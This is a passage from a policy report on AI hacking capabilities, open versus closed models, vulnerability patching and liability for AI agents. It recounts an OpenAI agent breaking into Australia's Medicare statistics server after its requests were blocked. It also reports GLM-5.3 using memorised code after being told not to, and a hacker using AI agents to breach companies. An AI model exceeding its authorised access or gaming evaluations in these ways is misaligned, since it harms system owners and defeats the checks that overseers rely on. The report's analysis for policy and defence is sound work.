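Kimi K3 could not achieve code execution, but another open-weight model soon did. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic on the same benchmark. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its ability to produce exploits, and four months later anyone could download a model that was about as good at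 it.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It reached that view independently of Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial reason to make GLM-5.3 sound dangerous. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test.

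Irregular also found a reason to be careful with such scores, because in separate tests GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after being told not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that relies on memorised code may do worse on unpublished flaws, but a criminal attacking a hospital with unpatched software can use a remembered exploit as effectively as a new one.

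Closed models have moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no way in built on purpose. The two models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

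The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with hacking ability comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the four-to-six-month lag given by the centre would mean such a model arrives between January and March.

### The model and the system around it

All these rules aim to control the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that this is a mistake, because hacking ability is a property of the whole system, including the model, the software that directs it (the harness) and the way people test it. An attacker who can't get a frontier model might therefore make up some of the difference with a better harness.

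The main experiment used a model with 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary home computer. The researchers put it inside a program that searched code for suspicious patterns, drew on a hand-written collection of exploits, and ran the target software to check which flaws were real. The full system found all nine flaws they had planted. Without the hand-made parts, the model pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine and could not crash the target with any of them.

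This is good evidence that a harness can handle most of the task, but much weaker evidence that a small model can replace a large one, because the harness's builders supplied the knowledge the model lacked. They also planted the flaws, whereas an attacker would not know in advance what to look for.

A study that Riegler and colleagues cite is more worrying. In it, a program automatically improved the harness around an open-weight model. The resulting system found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The work took seven days on 192 chips. If the chips were H100s, their total would be about a quarter of the threshold in the November chip rule.

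The choice of model still matters a great deal. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the two newest models gained complete control in every attempt, while an older one never gained access. Riegler and colleagues accept this and call restrictions on models necessary but insufficient. They also want whoever builds and controls a harness to assess what the whole system can do, a duty that current law does not clearly give to anyone.

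They also question the tests that regulators use to decide which models are dangerous. In another experiment, a group of small models sent 225 harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge rated 40 per cent of them successful. A researcher who read the responses to those successful requests found nothing usable in any of them. The researcher worked alone and kept no record of individual decisions, but automated graders using a stricter published standard also rated the model's answers far less harmful than the first judge had. A government that relied on the first score could have restricted the wrong model.

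### What would settle the question

The record already shows fairly clearly that controls on cyberweapons can punish a company that sells them and delay ordinary buyers, but have not kept the techniques from determined governments or criminals. For AI models, it would be useful to measure how long each new hacking ability stays exclusive to closed models. The same testers would have to give open-weight and closed models the same new, unpublished tasks, let each use the best available harness, and repeat the tests over several generations of models.

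Zero Energy would be a good first test. If an open-weight model breaks into it by spring 2027, restriction will again have delayed the spread by only a few months. If none has done so by the end of 2027, despite serious attempts to get the models' best performance, the case for restriction will be much stronger. Testers would then need to find out why, because the lag could grow if chip controls worked or if Beijing told its companies to stop publishing their best models.

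## Whether restricted access helps defenders more than attackers

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, restricting a closed model gives defenders roughly that long to repair flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May describes this head start as an "asymmetric advantage" for the most important defenders.

To use the time that restricted access gives them, defenders must find a flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix that works, and install it on every machine that runs the program. An attacker needs only one flaw and one machine without the fix. Finding flaws faster therefore does little for defenders if the other three steps stay slow.

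### Finding flaws

AI has made the search for software flaws much faster. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Each task took 45 minutes on average and cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

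Google's agent Big Sleep showed how much defenders gain by searching early. In October 2024 it found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite, and the developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet reached an official release, so users did not have to install a fix. The SQLite flaw that Google announced in July 2025 was more urgent because attackers already knew of it.

The numbers have since grown much larger. Anthropic and about 50 partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in Glasswing's first weeks. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the run produced 948 working exploits at about $1,279 each, and that any one of them would give an ordinary user full control of a desktop machine. A hacking contest had previously paid $20,000 for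 one such exploit.

### Reporting and fixing them

Glasswing's results are much weaker in the stages after the search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic publishes counts of reports and patches for the open-source part of the project. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the counts for May, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures for November.

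| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the reports already waiting, even if Anthropic sent no more. The actual time would probably be somewhat shorter, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and will reject some reports as harmless.

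Human review is the bottleneck, and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the candidates by November. They judged 94 per cent of those to be real, but that includes flaws others had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check, leaving the checking to people who are often volunteers. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down.

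The maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

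VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, calls the project's record "a staggering failure". It counts the 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixed. Cornelißen (2026) replies in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Neither count includes the vulnerabilities that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fix in their own products.

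This omission matters because companies fix their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But the public has to take most of the partners' results on trust, as the security expert Bruce Schneier complains (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

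AI can also help write fixes. By October 2025, Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and a person had reviewed each one. Review is harder to speed up, since a bad patch can break a working system. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). These customers get fixes sooner but accept a higher risk of faulty software.

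Glasswing's head start was probably too short for most open-source projects. By early September, a few weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, Anthropic had counted 26,153 candidate vulnerabilities and 421 open-source patches. A few months may well have been enough for a company such as Mozilla, which controls its own code and updates its users' browsers automatically.

### Installing the fix

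Once a patch is published, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, which they can find by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. AI makes this comparison faster. Help Net Security reports that Google has found at least one criminal operation that turns newly released patches into working attacks without human involvement. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they discuss and write their fixes in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can build exploits from these public clues, which weakens the custom of keeping a flaw quiet until the fix is ready.

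A fix can be slow to reach the servers that need it. This autumn an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, and the kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many of the world's servers, still listed their versions as vulnerable. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be reachable through the flaw and saw strangers scanning for them. Hackaday had seen no mass attack by early November.

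The volume of patches adds to defenders' work. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Few of them will ever matter to a given organisation. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued this year, only about 200 are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A hospital with one technician can start with that list, although a flaw is added only after somebody has been attacked.

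### What attackers can already do cheaply

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre looked at attackers' costs in March 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise its findings. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor from eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

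None of those public models finished the attack, but the March limits lasted only a few weeks before Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network. AI-run attacks may remain noisy for longer, but that protects only organisations with someone to read the alerts.

Criminals have used AI models weaker than the strongest ones to carry out attacks. On 19 October, Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* described a campaign that Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge had watched through a badly secured control program. The hacker instructed the AI agents in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Starting on 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into those of over 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

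Fagerland estimated the cost at $5,000, or about $4 per site attempted and $50 per success. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

The agents seem to have run on a mixture of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which is sold to the public. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public therefore did not stop this hacker. Restriction may still have been useful, since with a stronger model the hacker might have broken into many more of the 1,200 sites. But the case supports the warning by Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, that access controls fail once capable models are widely available.

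### Why the balance differs between organisations

Scholars of war use "offence–defence balance" for whether attacking or defending is easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things people mean by it, such as the amount of damage, the difficulty of an attack or the risk of war. It concludes that asking how AI will shift the balance is more useful than asking which side is ahead.

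The political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that cyberspace as a whole has no single balance between offense and defense. For a particular attacker and defender, she compared the value of attacking minus its cost with the value of defending minus its cost. The costs depend mostly on how skilfully each organisation manages complicated technology. Attackers often win because defenders manage their systems badly and because stealing a file is a simple goal. Causing precise physical damage is much harder, and she estimated that Stuxnet very probably cost its makers more than it cost Iran.

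Slayton's argument implies that the same AI model can help one defender and harm another. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply similar reasoning to what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Cheap AI makes these organisations worth attacking, so more attackers will try more often. It also lets attackers develop exploits sooner, so catching up with today's good practice will no longer be enough. Murphy and Stone expect these organisations to spend more on defence, but probably only after suffering substantial damage.

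Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a software maker publishes a patch and attackers have a working exploit two days later. A firm that installs the patch in one day is protected before the exploit exists, while a hospital that takes thirty days is exposed for 28. If attackers had instead found the flaw first and used it for twenty days before the patch came out, the firm would have been exposed for 21 days and the hospital for 50.

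| What happens | Days the firm is exposed | Days the hospital is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw first | 0 | 28 |
| Attackers find the flaw first | 21 | 50 |
| Nobody finds the flaw | 0 | 0 |

If attackers would otherwise have found the flaw, a head start helps both organisations, saving the firm 21 days of exposure and the hospital 22. But if nobody else would have found it, attackers learn of the flaw from the patch, which leaves the hospital exposed for 28 days.

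Let *p* be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own. The hospital can expect 50*p* days of exposure without the defenders' search and 28 days with it. The search never leaves the firm worse off, but it makes the hospital safer only if 50*p* is more than 28, which means *p* must be above 56 per cent. If the hospital could patch in ten days, the figures would fall to 30*p* and 8, and *p* would only have to be above 27 per cent.

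Days of exposure are a crude measure, since an attacker may never target the hospital. The example also leaves out protections that work without a patch. Anthropic recommends several, including requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs. For slow organisations, these measures could do more than early access to a model, because they would also have helped against attackers who used ordinary public models.

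### The government's version of the same choice

Governments faced a similar choice long before AI could find flaws. When an American agency discovers a zero-day, officials decide whether to tell the product's maker or keep the flaw for spying and attack. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

1. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
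2. The secretariat alerts the other members within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree and cannot settle the matter, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Ten departments and agencies sit on it, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. A member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
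4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board weighs how many people use the product, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, how likely others are to find it, and whether users would install a patch. The last two questions are the same as in the hospital example.

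Critics object that the NSA runs the review's secretariat even though it has the most to lose from disclosure. They also object to an exemption for flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private sellers. An agency can avoid review by buying a tool without asking how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of a gunman who had killed people in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

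Secrecy makes the results hard to judge. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say whether it had used them first. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in an earlier year, according to the first public figures under the charter. Those figures did not include how many flaws it kept. Some former intelligence officials object instead that the process gives away expensive tools while rivals disclose nothing.

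Two studies in 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied about 200 exploits from a private stockpile and estimated a rate of roughly 6 per cent a year. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers and other software, and found that 15 to 20 per cent had a second discoverer within a year. At the lower rate, keeping a flaw secret for a year carries a fairly low risk that someone else will find it, but a thief could still steal the exploit, as happened with EternalBlue.

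AI has probably raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, says it has seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, although Anthropic's own models may have produced some of those entries twice. If rediscovery is becoming common, a secret flaw is a worse investment for a spy agency. The agency also gives up less by disclosing the flaw when a replacement costs about $1,279.

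Anthropic now also has a stockpile of possible software vulnerabilities, though it did not set out to build one. Nearly 33,000 remained unreported in November because people could not check them fast enough. Many will prove harmless or already known, but a thief who copied the list could start working on the rest long before the software's maintainers learned of them.

### What would settle the question

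The most useful number would be *p*, the share of flaws that attackers would have found anyway. Anthropic could help estimate it by publishing how many of its unreported findings other people went on to report, and how long after Anthropic found them. VulnCheck credits 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and has found attackers using only two of them. That could mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time. Telling which would require records of when each large group of users installed the patch and when the first attack came.

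A fairer test would choose at random which defenders get help first. Anthropic or OpenAI could list open-source projects of similar importance, scan a randomly chosen half first, and compare attacks on the two halves over the following year. If hospitals want to use a restricted model to examine their own networks, the developer could admit qualified ones in random order and compare break-ins at those admitted early with break-ins at those still waiting. Investigators would also need to record which model each attacker used, as Fagerland did, because a restriction cannot have prevented an attack that a public model could carry out.

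## Who can be held to account

Whoever decides which defenders get a restricted model will sometimes choose badly, and operators of powerful agents will sometimes lose control of them. People harmed by these mistakes need to know about them and have someone to hold to account.

### Five questions for each rule-setter

The table compares rule-setters by whether they publish their criteria, whether they give notice before they act, whether someone can appeal to a different body, whether anyone independent checks their work, and whether an injured person can get redress. Governments have two columns because the answers for an order and a statute are very different.

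| | US government by order (June 2026 directive) | EU by statute (AI Act) | Companies (safety and access policies) | International bodies (UN cyber norms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | Yes | Safety thresholds often; choice of customers mostly not | Yes, but loosely worded |
| Notice | None | Two years between the law's start and enforcement | The company decides | Years of talks |
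| Appeal | To a court, on narrow grounds | To the EU's Court of Justice | Usually none | None |
| Independent check | Questions in Congress | Courts and the European Parliament | Outside testers, by invitation | None |
| Redress | None apparent | Separate lawsuits in national courts | Lawsuits | None |

The June order looks more like a company's private decision than like the European statute. How a rule-setter reaches its decisions therefore matters at least as much as whether it is a government or a company. The US Commerce Department, which sent the unexplained June letter, also published November's detailed rule on AI chips, so it can evidently publish a rule when it has time to write one.

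A company can choose to do well on the first four questions, but it can also reverse that choice. Anthropic can ask METR's testers to leave, and it has already dropped one published promise. The UN's poor answers do less harm for now because it can't order anyone to do anything. An AI inspectorate with access to company sites would need an appeal procedure from the start.

None of the four gives victims good redress. The European Commission can fine a developer, but the fine does not repair a hospital's network. The AI Act also largely excludes models that developers keep for their own use, and an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June.

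### The Medicare break-in

A government agency, Services Australia, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching public spending on health. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Medicare's statistics website, which also blocked its requests, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026).

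The agent found that the website's server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface without requiring an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or anyone's login details.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the break-in until nine days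 after the email.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and another 29 to report it. Australia already requires firms to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes a similar duty for AI companies as one option. Under a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But only better monitoring could have helped the company discover sooner what its agent had done. The government was largely to blame for the last nine days of delay, though a phone call to the right office would have avoided most of them.

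Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public at the United Nations in late September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned to warn people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state websites and told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

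Kwon also agreed that nobody might have discovered the Medicare break-in if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australia's ability to hold OpenAI to account depended on it reporting itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome compulsory reporting. They lose little by saying so, since a law would put the same duty on their competitors.

The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies, and it wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

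### Australia's 18 recommendations

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a separate review by its own agencies and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes three that deal with accountability:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misbehaving agents.
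- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider criminal penalties for very serious breaches of regulation, or a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

A government that accepts a recommendation to consider something commits itself to very little. The new regulator that Albanese announced the same day would go further, because it could impose significant penalties. Companies would have to report incidents quickly and let outsiders evaluate their models. Parliament is due to receive the legislation in 2027.

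The new offence would fill a gap. Under Australian federal law, breaking into restricted data is a crime if a person intends the access and knows that nobody has authorised it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this access. A company could commit the proposed offence without intent, if it developed a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Britain has a similar law on bribery, under which a company must show that it had adequate procedures to stop its staff from paying bribes.

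Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet. Parliament could prevent prompt reports from being used as evidence and still punish concealment. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability, arguing that the companies are almost too rich to fine. His university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI.

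The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. His government has also kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons, so Australians can read the agencies' recommendations but not their findings, including those about the nine days in Canberra.

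### Who might be sued

Suppose a travel agency in Texas uses an AI agent to look for cheap hotel rooms. A hotel chain's website blocks access to its wholesale prices, so the agent breaks in. The booking system fails for two days, and guests' passport details end up on a public website. Three companies might face a lawsuit.

| Defendant | Likely claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | It trained or designed the agent carelessly, sold a defective product, or gave too little warning | Showing that software is a product, or that better safeguards would have prevented the break-in |
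| The travel agency, as operator | It gave the agent too much freedom or failed to supervise it | Showing that a small business should have foreseen the attack |
| The hotel chain, as the breached firm | It protected its guests' details badly | The chain is a victim too, and guests must show that the leak harmed them |

Most of these claims would rest on negligence. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel in Washington that the commission's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could also apply, as reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel*. Courts would look at the company's conduct and would not treat the model as the responsible party.

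The injury could be the hardest part to prove. American courts often refuse to let a stranger recover purely financial losses through negligence, and the hotel's lost bookings might count as such losses. A European directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026 confirms that software is a product, but it allows only individuals to claim, and only for personal injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Neither the hotel's lost income nor the leak of the passport details by itself would qualify.

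Victims of the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins would find it easier to decide whom to sue, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. The decision is harder when a person planned the crime. Most victims have no practical way to sue the hacker who used agents against more than 1,200 websites this autumn. His agents seem to have run on two companies' models, and a developer can argue that it did not cause a criminal's decision. If he had used a downloaded model that several people had modified, the victims might not know which of them to sue.

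Contracts may move the cost to the party least able to pay. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The hotel chain never signed those terms, so it could still sue the developer. But the travel agency may be unable to recover from the developer what it has to pay the hotel.

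Executives at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in early December disagreed about who should be responsible for attacks. Steve Cahillane, who runs the food company Kraft Heinz, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" from the companies that create the models, though he was unsure who should pay for attacks. Carol Tomé of the delivery company UPS said she would feel very responsible if something happened to her company's data, but that the answer would depend on the situation. She added that seven days, once a normal time to fix a flaw, was now too long.

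Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, compared the question to whether a computer manufacturer should be liable when someone uses its machine to do harm. The comparison fits the hacker, who chose to attack, but not the Medicare agent, because a computer doesn't pick a target its owner never mentioned.

### What the bills would change

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts doubt that existing American law covers AI agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, generally requires someone to have accessed a computer knowingly or intentionally. Unless Congress changes the law, victims may be able to sue only under older rules that judges will have to stretch to cover these agents.

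Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the **AI Agent Accountability Act** on 1 October. It would extend the hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but did not build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop the conduct, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

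Recklessness is a state of mind, so a court might struggle to find it in software. Hawley's plan, as he describes it in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, avoids this problem because the test is whether a person designed or deployed the agent recklessly. The words "had reason to know" also help, because without them a developer could protect itself by never testing for hacking ability. OpenAI does run such tests, so in a case like Medicare the dispute would mostly be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

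Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the **CLAIM Act** on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This would help the hotel chain, which has no contract with the developer. Crowell & Moring read the bill as also covering operators.

The **SAFE draft** by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy works mainly through inspection and federal standards, but it could also affect lawsuits, because American courts often treat a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. If a federal standard required developers to keep agents out of systems they had no permission to enter, the hotel's lawyers could cite a breach, and a careful developer would know in advance what it had to do. Hawley and Murphy's bill instead leaves courts to define "reasonable safeguards" case by case.

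Hawley predicts that developers who expect to pay for damage will take more care, which is probably true when losses are large. But the Medicare break-in seems to have cost the government little beyond staff time and repairs, so damages alone would hardly have affected OpenAI. The same flaw in a hospital's live systems could have been disastrous. Mandatory reporting would catch near misses like this one, which lawsuits give developers almost no incentive to prevent.

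A very large attack creates the opposite problem, because the losses could exceed what a developer is worth. The Washington panel discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear plants carry private insurance and all their operators contribute if an accident's damages exceed that coverage. A similar scheme would give AI developers a reason to monitor one another's safety. But the nuclear scheme also caps the industry's liability, and with only about five frontier developers, an AI fund would have few contributors.

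### WhatsApp against NSO Group

A company can enforce a limit on hacking if a court agrees with it. In 2019 the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to send its Pegasus spyware to about 1,400 devices, including those of journalists, lawyers and human rights activists. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, fixed the flaw and sued NSO in California that October.

NSO argued that it deserved immunity because it worked for foreign governments. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and California hacking laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service.

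In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of responding to the attack and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive part to nine times the compensation, because courts seldom allow a higher ratio:

9 × $444,719 ≈ $4.0 million

She also issued a permanent injunction barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business, so the injunction probably mattered more to the company than the smaller award. NSO appealed.

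WhatsApp had to act within the law to get this result. It published its terms, named the conduct it objected to and let a judge and jury decide, and NSO could defend itself at every stage. But the case took six years, and the governments that chose the targets were not defendants. The compensation was for WhatsApp's costs, so the people whose phones NSO had attacked received none of it as damages.

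### Elected governments and private refusal

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute gives the main democratic argument for public control in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. A company exists to sell products and earn returns for investors, whereas a democratic state exists to serve all its people. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, so the government should decide when the two disagree about a technology that affects everyone. After OpenAI signed a defence contract, Sam Altman also wrote that it might be better if the most advanced AI were a government project.

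The usual reply is that governments abuse these powers. NSO's customers were governments, and their targets included reporters and activists whose work helps voters judge those in power. In the Pentagon dispute, one court found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. If every supplier had to do whatever an official called lawful, perhaps nobody outside the government would learn of an abuse in time to object.

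Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock an iPhone forced the government to defend its demand in public. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI open the San Bernardino gunman's phone. Apple fought the order publicly, and the FBI dropped the case after buying another way in. The FBI got into the phone without making Apple weaken the security of its other customers' phones.

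Wroe's argument succeeds when a legislature has passed a public law and courts can check how officials apply it. A company that dislikes such a law can campaign against it or challenge it in court, but it should not have a veto. The argument is much weaker for a private letter or a classified programme, since voters can't punish a decision they don't know about.

A firm's refusal is a useful check when the firm states it openly, a court can hear the dispute and the government can buy elsewhere. If the government has no other supplier, the refusal comes close to a veto, as when Elon Musk declined to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea.

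Both arguments assume that the people affected live under the government in question. Australians do not elect OpenAI's directors or the American officials who oversee it, and their own parliament has not yet required the company to report incidents like the one in June.
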